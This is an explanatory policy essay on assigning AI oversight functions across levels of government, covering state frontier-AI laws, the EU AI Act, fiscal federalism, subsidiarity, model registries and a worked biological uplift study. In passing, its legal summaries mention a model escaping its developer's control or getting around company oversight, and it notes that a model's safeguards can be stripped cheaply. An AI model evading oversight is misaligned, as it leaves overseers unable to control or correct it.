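# Allocating AI oversight across levels of government: standards, audits and deployment

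## Oversight functions, levels of government and the public-service model

AI oversight means finding out what advanced AI models can do, deciding how much risk from them is acceptable, and making the people who build and use them act accordingly. Governments at several levels now do parts of this work. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that train the most capable models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, the European Union has a single AI Act whose enforcement the European Commission shares with national authorities, and the United Kingdom has an institute that evaluates advanced models but no general AI regulator.

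In *Multilevel Governance*, Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020) describe how, over seventy years, the authority to make binding decisions moved from central states up to international institutions and down to regions. A legislator who wants to oversee AI can therefore choose among several levels of government and give them different jobs.

### Seven oversight functions

Suppose somebody suspects that a company's AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Dealing with that suspicion takes at least seven separate jobs, or oversight functions.

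1. Writing the test method. Somebody has to decide what tasks the tester gives the model, with which tools and how many attempts, and how to score and report the answers. The product is an evaluation standard.
2. Setting the threshold, meaning the result at which a duty, a safeguard or a ban applies. A good test can measure how much the model helps the amateur and still leave open how much help is too much. The measurement is mostly a technical matter, while the cut-off depends on how much risk a society will accept.
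3. Collecting evidence, by running the test, reading the company's internal records, questioning its staff or taking in reports of accidents.
4. Judging the evidence against the threshold, and deciding whether what the company told the public is true.
5. Permitting or blocking release.
6. Punishing breaches, for instance with fines.
7. Operating the system. A hospital or a tax office that runs the model in its daily work has to supervise it there and answer for the results.

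An audit joins two of these jobs, collecting evidence and judging it, and puts both in the hands of someone other than the developer.

Existing laws already separate these functions, sometimes oddly. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The legislature set the scale of harm the framework must address: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. Nearly everything else is up to the company. It chooses which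 test results count as a warning sign, runs the tests or hires someone to run them, interprets the results, and decides whether to release the model, while the state mostly receives documents.

However, the framework does bind the company that wrote it. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty in both California and New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Having a public official enforce rules that the company writes is workable, but it gives a cautious developer some reason to promise less. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois later became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their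 compliance.

### Four levels of government

Subnational governments are states, provinces, regions and cities. California's Office of Emergency Services can collect and review reports of serious AI incidents and pass them on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. New York gave the equivalent job to a new office in its financial regulator, and Illinois gave it to its emergency management agency. Cities have almost no part in this oversight. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a US law firm's analysis, California and Illinois both bar their local governments from regulating AI, and New York's act does not address this.

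At the national level, the UK AI Security Institute can test advanced models and research their risks, but it cannot keep a model off the market.

The EU is the main example of a supranational level of government, whose law binds companies directly, unlike ordinary international cooperation. The European Commission, which houses an AI Office for this purpose, can designate a model as posing "systemic risk", which places extra duties on the company behind it.

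International bodies are made up of many states and usually deal with companies only through those states or by invitation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, can recommend principles for AI and publish reports that companies submit voluntarily, but it cannot fine a company or inspect one without its consent.

### Three meanings of deployment

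The word "deployment" needs care, because American and European laws attach it to different parties.

California defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition. Under these definitions, therefore, the developer deploys a model by releasing it.

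The AI Act calls that step "placing on the market", which *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines as the first supply of a model on the EU market, whether or not the supplier charges for it. A "deployer" is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", other than for private purposes, in the wording that the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, reproduces. If a bank rents a model to screen loan applications, the bank is the deployer in the European sense, even though the model's developer has deployed it in the Californian sense.

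A benefits office might use the same model as the bank, but to screen claims. European law makes the office a deployer too, because the definition expressly includes public authorities. But claimants cannot switch to another benefits office, and the government both uses the system and oversees its users. Government operation is therefore a third meaning of deployment, alongside release by a firm and use by a customer.

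A developer can also run a powerful model internally, which falls under none of the three. SB 53 has separate provisions for this. The company's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. New York imposes the same two duties and adds that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Filing it involves no official judgement about whether the model is safe.

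### Which developers the laws reach

Training a model adjusts its numerical parameters through many arithmetic operations, and legislators use the number of operations as a proxy for capability. All three state acts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model.

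To get a feeling for the number, there is a rough rule that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a fragment of a word:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active on every token, passes 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens of text.

The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are frontier developers that also had gross revenue above $500 million, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding these duties by placing its models in a small subsidiary. In California, a start-up with revenue of $100 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents, and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic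 risk. It does not have to publish a frontier AI framework.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model above 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider can contest this by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no such risk. Under the AI Act's recital 112, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the provider should notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. A company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train therefore has duties under EU law but none under the three American acts.

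McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the shared threshold in the American state laws to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which required developers of models above 10^26 operations to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the threshold. South Korea also uses 10^26 operations as part of its definition of "high-performance" AI.

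The concern is what a model can do, but counting training operations is more practical because a company knows its computing budget before training starts and learns the model's abilities only afterwards. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether an outsider could check. A count of operations meets both criteria fairly well, but it is a weaker measure of danger because better training methods can produce the same ability from less computing. California's legislature acknowledged this limitation in the act's opening findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further law.

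As of December 2026, only California's act is in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028.

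### How public administration divides the work

Governments have long divided work between levels in other fields, and people who design AI oversight often borrow those arrangements. Three come up repeatedly.

English schools follow what may be called the public-service model, in which the centre sets standards, an inspectorate checks, and local public bodies deliver the service. The Department for Education sets the national curriculum, the tests at the end of primary school, and the score that counts as the expected standard. Ofsted, the national inspectorate, has a legal right to enter schools and see their records, and it publishes what it finds. Local councils and academy trusts (publicly funded charities) employ the teachers and run the schools. If Ofsted finds that a school is failing, the education secretary, not Ofsted, has the power to take it over and can hand it to a different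 trust. All of these bodies are publicly funded, which is one reason to ask later whether the model suits private firms.

In most fields, Germany's sixteen regional governments, the Länder, carry out federal law as their own responsibility under Article 83 of the constitution, with no national inspectorate between them and the federal government. Tesla's car factory at Grünheide, outside Berlin, is an example. The federal parliament wrote the pollution law that governs large industrial plants. The environment office of the Land of Brandenburg received Tesla's application, heard residents' objections and granted the final permit, with conditions, in March 2022. In this kind of administration, the federal government supervises only whether a Land applies the law correctly, and cannot change a decision just because it would have weighed the case differently.

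The United States has a looser arrangement for workplace safety, because its Constitution does not let Congress order states to run federal programmes. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets national minimum standards and sends out its own inspectors, but a state can submit a plan to do the job itself. If the state's standards are at least as effective as the federal ones, OSHA approves the plan, pays up to half the cost and monitors the state's performance. About twenty states run such plans for private employers. They may set stricter rules than the federal minimum. California, for example, adopted a rule protecting outdoor workers from heat in 2005, and OSHA did not propose a national one until 2024. If a state chooses not to run a plan, or OSHA withdraws its approval, federal inspectors do the work.

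In workplace safety, a federal agency decides whether a state's rules are good enough. The frontier AI acts contain something like the reverse of this arrangement. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rule. A developer that follows the designated federal text then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty.

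### General-purpose governments and single-task bodies

All three arrangements divide the work among existing levels of government. Another option is to create a new body for a single task. *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2003), the standard account of that choice, distinguishes two types of multi-level governance.

Type I consists of the general-purpose governments of towns, regions, nations and the EU. Each handles many subjects, usually with its own legislature, executive and courts. There are only a few levels, each nested inside the next, so a citizen belongs to exactly one government at each level. These governments last for decades, and reformers mostly move tasks between them without changing their boundaries.

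Type II consists of bodies that each do one thing. Hooghe and Marks's examples include monitoring the water quality of a particular river, settling international trade disputes and selecting a software standard. Such bodies can overlap and work at any geographical scale, and governments create and dissolve them as needs change. The United States had 12,340 special districts in 1952 and 35,356 in 2002, and 91 percent of these had a single function, such as fire protection or sewerage. International organisations are similarly fluid. Of the 1,063 that existed in 1981, only 723 remained ten years later, whereas two-thirds of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had lasted fifty years.

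Type I and Type II deal differently with the difficulty of bargaining between jurisdictions. When one jurisdiction's decisions affect another, the two have to bargain, and each additional party makes that harder. Two governments that deal with each other repeatedly can hold each other to an agreement, since either can retaliate next time. When there are many governments, it is difficult to punish one that breaks an agreement and tempting to leave the effort to others. Type I keeps the bargaining manageable by having few governments and giving each a large bundle of subjects, which also lets them trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. Type II allows any number of bodies but divides the tasks so that they seldom need to deal with each other. Hooghe and Marks think the types complement each other and observe that single-task bodies generally sit inside a framework of general-purpose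 governments.

Hooghe and Marks cite scholars on both sides of the dispute over how cleanly tasks can be separated. In AI oversight, the answer probably varies by function. A threshold for help with making a virus has to be set on the scale of a particular test. If one body sets the threshold and another revises the test, the revision changes what the threshold means without changing the threshold itself, so the two bodies would have to talk constantly. Fining a company for a late incident report requires hardly any contact with the people who write the tests.

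Most existing AI bodies are not strictly Type II jurisdictions. The UK AI Security Institute has a single task, but it is part of a national government and answers to its ministers. A body that several states jointly owned and that only tested models would qualify.

### Eight jurisdictions, different combinations

National governments combine oversight functions quite differently. Prabhakar and colleagues compared China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, which is supranational. They examined each one's full set of laws, institutions and guidance, because comparing only the headline statutes misses a lot. They describe what governments have committed to on paper and draw no conclusions about how well it works.

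Singapore and Japan show that a government can support AI testing or pass an AI law without creating fines. Singapore's government gives companies AI Verify, a testing and reporting framework, and detailed guidance that has covered AI agents since January 2026. Using them is voluntary, and the frameworks themselves create no penalties. Japan has a statute, fully in force since September 2025, that lets the government ask companies for information, issue guidance and publicly disclose noncompliance, but not fine private firms.

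The British government asks existing regulators, such as the data protection and financial authorities, to apply five broad principles within their current powers. It leaves the testing of advanced models to the AI Security Institute, so the body that knows the models best is separate from those that can act against a company. China also builds on existing institutions but imposes binding duties. Several instruments set rules for providers of public-facing generative AI on security assessment, training data and the labelling of synthetic content. South Korea combined industrial support and safety duties in a single act, in force since January 2026, which has separate provisions for AI in sensitive fields and for models above its computing threshold. India's binding rules mostly concern personal data. Its AI guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary but propose a safety institute and an incident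 database.

The United States fits the comparison least well. At the federal level, Prabhakar and colleagues find a voluntary risk-management framework from the standards agency NIST, sectoral agencies working under older laws, and executive policy that changed direction in January 2025. Their method excludes subnational law unless the evaluator declares a wider scope. This keeps national scores comparable, but it leaves out the California, New York and Illinois acts, which contain the duties specific to frontier developers.

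## Tests for choosing the level of government

Most economists who ask which level of government should do a job start from a theorem that Wallace Oates published in 1972. Oates had local services such as parks and policing in mind, but he later noted in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002) that the question covers regulatory powers too.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

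The theorem compares two arrangements. Either each jurisdiction chooses the level of a service that suits its own residents, or a central government picks a single level for everybody. Oates showed that local choice always does at least as well, and usually better, if two conditions hold:

1. There are no spillovers, meaning that one jurisdiction's choice neither helps nor harms the residents of another.
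2. There are no savings from central provision, meaning that doing the job once for everybody is no cheaper than doing it separately.

The reasoning is short. Whatever uniform level the centre picks, each jurisdiction could have picked it too. Local choice therefore can't do worse, and it does better wherever residents want something different. (This takes for granted that local governments choose well for their own residents, which matters later.)

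The case for decentralising depends on the assumption that a central government would set uniform rules. If it could set strict rules in one region and lenient rules in another, it could copy whatever the regions would have chosen and also deal with the spillovers. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, a review of the research, report that almost all analysis of public goods assumes uniformity within a jurisdiction. They concede this is not entirely realistic, since the quality of schools and policing varies within a single city, but defend it as a useful approximation.

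Oates replied to the objection that a central agency has trouble finding out what people in each place want and what it would cost to provide. He added that even a fully informed centre would face political pressure to treat everyone equally, which makes it hard to give one area more than another. The economist Anke Kessler later connected the two points in a model where delegates to a central legislature have reasons to misreport what their regions need. Because the legislature can't rely on what they tell it, it often ends up with a uniform policy. Spending data from American municipalities fit her predictions. If she is right, central politics tends to produce uniformity, so economists don't have to assume it.

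For AI, the strength of the information argument depends on the function being assigned. A state government has no special knowledge of whether a model can help somebody make a virus, because the developer and a few specialist testers hold that knowledge. But it may know a great deal about its own schools and hospitals.

### A worked example

Suppose two states regulate AI on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10. One wants a 4 and the other wants an 8. Each state's loss is the squared distance between the rule it gets and the rule it wants, so a rule two points off causes four times the loss of a rule one point off.

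The best uniform rule is 6, and it costs

(6 − 4)² + (6 − 8)² = 4 + 4 = 8.

Under separate rules, each state gets exactly the rule it wants, so this loss is 0. But separate rules cause two other losses. Let S be the extra cross-border harm compared with the uniform rule, and let D be the cost of companies complying twice. Centralising is better only if S + D exceeds 8.

The best uniform rule for two ideals a and b produces a loss of (a − b)²/2, so the loss is 2 for a gap of two points and 18 for a gap of six. Disagreement between states is therefore a strong reason to keep rules separate only when it is large. Agrawal and colleagues describe a more formal model by Besley and Coate with the same trade-off, in which decentralisation is better when spillovers are weak and centralisation is better when they are strong.

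The loss of 8 under a central rule assumes that the centre finds the best compromise. If the stricter state dominates the central legislature and imposes its own rule of 8, the lenient state loses 16, and S + D would have to exceed 16 to justify centralising. The loss of 0 under separate rules is also optimistic, because a company may find it cheaper to build one product that meets the stricter rule and sell it in both states. The lenient state then gets a rule of 8 that its voters never chose, and again loses 16. American disputes over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, are partly about this effect of one state's rules on another.

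The centre can also set a minimum and let states set stricter rules. With a minimum of 6, the lenient state moves up to 6 and the strict state stays at 8. If the cross-border harm comes from lax rules, a minimum of 6 prevents at least as much of that harm as a uniform rule of 6.

| Arrangement | Rules in the two states | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 4 and 8 | S + D |
| Central minimum | 6 and 8 | 4 + D |
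| Uniform rule | 6 and 6 | 8 |

The minimum beats separate rules when S is above 4, and it beats the uniform rule when D is below 4. So spillovers alone usually justify only a minimum. A uniform rule is justified only when duplication is also expensive.

A central government can sometimes use grants instead of rules. Agrawal and colleagues explain that local governments spend too little on services that also benefit their neighbours, because they count only the local benefit. A central government can correct this with a matching grant, which adds to local spending in proportion and is more generous where the spillovers are larger. For example, the federal government pays up to half the cost of state workplace-safety plans.

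The arithmetic helps identify why two people disagree about centralising, even though nobody can measure S and D for a real AI rule on a ten-point scale.

### A weapons test and a school rule

For a test of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the two states probably want nearly the same thing, say 7 and 8, so a uniform rule loses only half a point. S is very large, because an infectious agent crosses borders and a person in one state can use a model that a company released in the other. D is also large, because every extra test needs virologists, secure handling of dangerous information and weeks of the developer's time. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for shared technical protocols in AI governance, describes the general problem: without common standards, one jurisdiction may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, and companies have to repeat their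 assessments. On these figures, centralising is clearly better.

It is harder to decide which level of government should set the threshold for the same test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that the level of risk people will accept may vary between regions. States' ideal thresholds therefore differ more than their ideal test methods. But a state with a lenient threshold exposes its neighbours to as much risk as a state with a poor test. Centralising the threshold is as valuable as centralising the method, but it creates more disagreement.

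For a rule on chatbots in schools, suppose one state wants them in every classroom and the other wants almost none. If their positions are 2 and 9, a uniform rule produces a loss of 24.5. S is small because each state's choice mostly affects its own pupils. D is modest if a supplier can meet both rules by changing its settings. Separate rules are therefore better by a wide margin.

Another reason to keep the school rules separate, which the arithmetic leaves out, is that states can learn from each other's results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, children's early use of AI may influence how their skills and habits develop, and short-term adjustments are hard to tell from lasting changes. When nobody knows the right rule, two states that try different ones produce evidence that other states can use. A uniform rule would prevent this comparison. The central government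 could usefully fund common measurements and leave the rules to the states.

This applies to how a school uses a chatbot. But if the underlying model gives pupils dangerous medical advice, the same fault affects both states, and the calculation looks more like the one for the weapons test.

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people sort themselves among communities according to the public services they want, which strengthens the case for letting rules vary from place to place. The evidence that Agrawal and colleagues review is mixed. One study found that American communities have become more alike over time, when sorting should have made them more different, but another found that people do move into areas where toxic pollution has fallen. A family that strongly dislikes its state's school rule can at least consider moving, but moving would not put it out of reach of an engineered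 virus.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means relocating, or routing business through another jurisdiction, to avoid stricter rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. So far the companies have stayed where they are, but a strict government may lose a company and still face the risk. It may also weaken its rules in advance for fear of losing the company, and if its neighbours do the same, the result is a "race to the bottom". Governments can also compete this way deliberately. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, argues that writers on AI law have paid too little attention to how countries and companies use regulation strategically.

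Oates was sceptical that such races do much damage. He wrote that, in economic theory, competition for investment pushes governments towards efficient rules under some assumptions and towards lax ones under others. His best real-world evidence came from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the American states. The few studies of this period found no decline in pollution-control spending or environmental quality, and there were some signs of a race to the top. In a simulation of regions competing to tax mobile capital, losses were mostly around 3 percent of the revenue raised. Oates concluded that governments should harmonise rules case by case, where they can show a specific problem.

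How far this carries over to AI is doubtful. When a dirty factory leaves a strict region, much of its pollution leaves too, so the region gets less pollution in return for the lost jobs. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model in which this benefit is large enough to cancel the temptation to undercut neighbours, and regions reach an efficient result without a central government, though they regard such results as probably exceptions. The result depends on only part of the harm crossing the border. If an AI developer leaves, residents can still reach its models over the internet. The region loses the jobs and keeps most of the risk, which makes a race to the bottom more plausible than it was for factories.

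However, moving helps a company avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where the company is based. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to supplying the EU market, so a developer that moves its headquarters from Paris to Dubai must still comply if it wants European customers. Arbitrage is a bigger problem for training, internal use and the data centres where both happen, since a company can move these and keep its customers. *AI Governance Day*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), applies this reasoning to companies that rent out computing power. These companies can keep records of what their customers do and act against breaches, but without international cooperation both they and the AI developers may move to places with less oversight.

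### Subsidiarity

European law has its own test for choosing a level. Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out the principle of subsidiarity, which applies wherever the EU does not have exclusive power over a subject. There the Union may act "only if and in so far as" two things are both true:

- Insufficiency: the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves, whether through their national, regional or local governments.
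- Added value: the Union can achieve it better, because of the scale or effects of the action.

The words "in so far as" limit both when the Union may act and how much it may do. If member states can inspect schools or hospitals well but can't write a good test for weapons risk, the Union may write the test but should leave the inspections to them.

The school rule fails the insufficiency condition because France can regulate chatbots in French classrooms itself, even if officials in Brussels would write a slightly better rule. The weapons test probably meets both conditions, if most of the 27 member states lack the specialists and the Union can bring them together.

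Subsidiarity protects the lower level more than the calculation with S and D does. Suppose S + D is 9. The uniform rule, at 8, is better by one point, so an economist would centralise. A lawyer applying subsidiarity could answer that the states are doing the job well enough, and that a small improvement doesn't entitle the Union to take it over. The European Parliament's fact sheet *The principle of subsidiarity* describes the aim as safeguarding the member states' ability to take decisions and action.

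The treaty doesn't define "sufficiently", so a lot depends on who decides. Under the treaty's subsidiarity protocol, any national parliament has eight weeks to object that a draft law breaches subsidiarity. If a third of them object, the proposal has to be reviewed. Legislators have to explain how a law complies with subsidiarity, but the EU's Court of Justice rarely reviews the explanation strictly. When Germany complained that a directive on bank deposit guarantees lacked such an explanation, the court ruled in 1997 that two short passages in the preamble were enough.

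### Which AI issues belong at the international level

Oates and the EU treaty are both concerned with levels inside a political union. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a policy paper from Oxford, ask which AI issues states should take to the international level, where there is no government to receive them. They use four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

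- Cross-border externalities, their term for spillovers.
- Regulatory arbitrage.
- Uneven governance capacity, meaning that some states lack the money or expertise to oversee AI themselves.
- Interoperability, meaning the need for national rules and standards to work together.

They applied these factors to nine policy areas across the governance of data, computing power and models.

| Policy area | Subject | Benefit of internationalising |
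|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Companies that rent out computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Whether a picture or text came from AI | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Tracking accidents and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | How developers find and reduce risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Use of personal information | Lower or mixed |
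| Data provenance | Where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who gets advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups | Lower or mixed |

Dennis and colleagues conclude that international cooperation is too complex and costly to attempt on everything, and that policymakers should use the results to set priorities. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a partner institute, goes a little further and recommends governing the four weaker areas nationally or with less internationalisation.

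The factors fit the worked example quite well. Externalities are S, and interoperability problems are a large part of D. Arbitrage makes S grow over time as companies move towards the most lenient jurisdiction. Uneven capacity is a new factor, because Oates's theorem assumes that each jurisdiction can choose and run a sensible policy.

All four factors are reasons to move a job to a higher level of government. None of them covers the disadvantage of giving states a rule they don't want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same four factors but also lists the drawbacks of coordination: it constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules, can require long negotiations, and leaves countries less room to adapt rules to their own circumstances. A policy area could do well on all four factors and still be a bad candidate for an international rule if states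 want very different things.

The policy areas are also broader than the oversight functions. "Model evaluations" could mean a common test method, which restricts states only a little, or a common pass mark, which restricts them a lot. A strong rating for the area supports a common test method much better than a common pass mark.

Chip distribution is the surprising entry, since chips routinely cross borders. A possible explanation is that states have opposing interests. A government that controls a vital part of chip production can restrict its rivals' supply without anyone's agreement, and it would lose that advantage if it let an international body decide.

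### An open-weight model

The criteria conflict badly for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that people can copy these models, modify them and run them where no developer is watching, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. S is close to its maximum because no country can reliably keep the files out.

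Countries also disagree about rules for open models almost as much as they could. Open models let researchers study advanced AI directly, and they give countries without a leading developer some independence from those that have one. Such a country may want very light rules, while another that fears a biological attack wants very strict ones. Because both sides of the calculation are large, weighing them no longer gives a clear answer.

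Only a government with power over the developer can stop it from publishing a model, and that government has to act before publication. Afterwards, other governments can punish people who misuse the model on their territory, but they can't recall the copies. The decision whether to allow publication therefore falls to the developer's home government, even though most of the possible victims live elsewhere and have no vote there.

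Only a few home governments matter, at least for now. Developers in the United States produced 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024, and developers in China produced 24.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover a large share of the spillover and require much less bargaining than a worldwide treaty. But it would do nothing about a capable developer in a third country, and it would leave out most of the people at risk. Other governments would still have to prepare their hospitals and computer networks for models they can't keep out.

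### Spillovers without a competent higher body

Neither the EU treaty's tests nor Oates's theorem helps much when a job has large spillovers but no higher body could do it well. Under the treaty, the job meets the insufficiency test, because the states can't do it adequately alone, but fails the added-value test, because the higher body wouldn't do it better. Oates's theorem assumes that the centre is capable.

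The worked example suggests how much this can matter. Suppose the two states hand their decision to a weak international body that can agree only on the most lenient rule any member will accept, say 1. The loss is (1 − 4)² + (1 − 8)² = 58, before counting any harm from the laxer rule. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) draws on the history of other international regimes and similarly concludes that an adaptable and powerful institution with a manageable mandate would be beneficial, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. The paper recommends monitoring existing efforts in the meantime.

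*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) presents the gap as less of a problem. It finds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI rules across countries, and argues that a network of governments, companies and standards bodies may suit the problem better than a hierarchy. It compares AI to finance, climate, food safety and sustainable forestry, where no single authority controls policy either. These examples show that networks are common, but they give less reason to rely on networks for catastrophic risks, where one member's failure could harm everyone and a network has no obvious way to make that member comply.

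For some functions, states can rely on each other's capacity. One country with good testers can examine a model, and others can accept the result under mutual recognition, an agreement to treat another jurisdiction's audit or approval as their own. This lowers D and helps states that have no testers, without a new international body. But it also makes states dependent on each other, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* warns that countries good at arranging mutual recognition could gain disproportionate influence over how the world governs AI. *Position* similarly warns that technical standards can shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries unless compliance is cheap.

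### A model registry

A model registry is a government database of advanced AI models and the companies responsible for them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register each qualifying model before public release, report details such as its size, training computing power and test results, and check the entry twice a year. Registration would not be a licence, and developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register.

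Governments already keep registries at several levels. New York, Amsterdam and Helsinki have registries of the algorithms their city governments use. China has a national registry of models, and the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. McKernon and colleagues think that local registries are quicker to set up and easier to fit to local law, while international ones have wider scope but need agreement among many more parties.

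Spillovers and interoperability both favour an international registry. The same model is sold in dozens of countries, and filling in a different form for each would duplicate work. McKernon and colleagues nevertheless choose the national level because of enforcement. They would mainly forbid businesses from using unregistered models, and secondarily fine developers a percentage of annual turnover. They think a government below the national level would struggle to exercise the legal power over many companies that both sanctions require. To limit duplication, they want countries to coordinate their registries' standards and share information.

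The argument for enforcement is sound, but it doesn't quite establish that the level has to be national. A registry needs a market that companies don't want to leave and courts that can make them pay. The EU and New York State have both, and neither is a nation. New York's disclosure statements for large developers will rely on that market and those courts from January 2027. However, the statements are much less detailed than the proposed registry entries, and nobody has yet tested the requirement against an unwilling developer.

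Secrecy is a better reason to keep the full database below the international level. The entries could reveal where a company keeps its hardware, how it designed a model and which dangerous abilities the tests found. McKernon and colleagues would restrict access to approved officials and let the public check only whether a model is registered. Each additional government with access could leak the information, so separate national databases in a common format are safer than one shared database, though less convenient.

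## Setting evaluation standards

Of the seven oversight functions, writing test methods looks like the easiest to hand to a high level of government. The discussion gets confused, though, because people use the word "standard" for three different things:

1. How to run a test and report it. This is the evaluation standard proper.
2. What result is acceptable, which is the threshold.
3. How an auditor must behave, for example by turning down work from a company in which it owns shares.

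In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) likewise warn against confusing auditing standards with standards for audits, and add that neither necessarily implies regulation.

The usual argument is that higher levels of government should set evaluation methods, while lower levels that answer to the people at risk should set thresholds. A model can explain virology equally well in Nairobi and Ottawa, so one test can serve both markets.

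### A biological uplift test, from design to pass mark

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that might help somebody develop a biological weapon by explaining information that is already public. The paper suggests measuring this risk with a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

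Suppose an institute recruits 200 people with no training in biology and splits them at random into two groups of 100. Everybody has to plan the same harmless laboratory procedure, which the institute chose because it takes similar skills to the dangerous one. One group may only search the internet, while the other may also ask the model. Experts then mark each plan as workable or not, without knowing who had the model. If 10 people succeed without the model and 20 succeed with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

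√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to about 20 points.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, list four qualities that an evaluation standard should secure. Applied to this test, they are:

- Internal validity: the result is true within the test itself. Random groups help, and so would more participants, since 100 per group leaves a very wide interval.
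- External validity: the result says something about the world outside. The harmless procedure has to be a good stand-in, and the testers have to try as hard as a real attacker would. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta for checking whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests without considering that users could cheaply strip out its safeguards.
- Reproducibility: a second team with the same materials and conditions gets consistent results.
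- Portability: other institutions can run the test on their own equipment without rebuilding it.

Almost nothing on this list depends on the country, which is a good reason to write the method once.

The argument for separating evaluation methods from thresholds is strongest when governments can apply different thresholds to the same study. Suppose one government blocks release when uplift exceeds 5 points and another when it exceeds 15. If the study's central estimate is 10, the first blocks the model and the second allows it, without either having to recruit another 200 people.

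However, the split is less clean than it looks. The lenient government's rule has to specify which number to compare with 15. If it uses the central estimate, the model passes. If it requires 95 percent confidence that the uplift is below 15, the model fails, because the interval reaches 20. Whether uncertainty counts against the developer is a decision about risk, even though it looks like a statistical detail. The choice of participants is also a decision about risk, because testing complete novices rather than biology students means deciding which attacker to worry about.

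A technical committee could therefore make half of the political decision without noticing. The best remedy is probably for the method to require a full report but set no pass mark. The report would include both groups' success rates, the interval, and results with the model's safeguards on and off. Whoever sets the threshold can then choose it openly.

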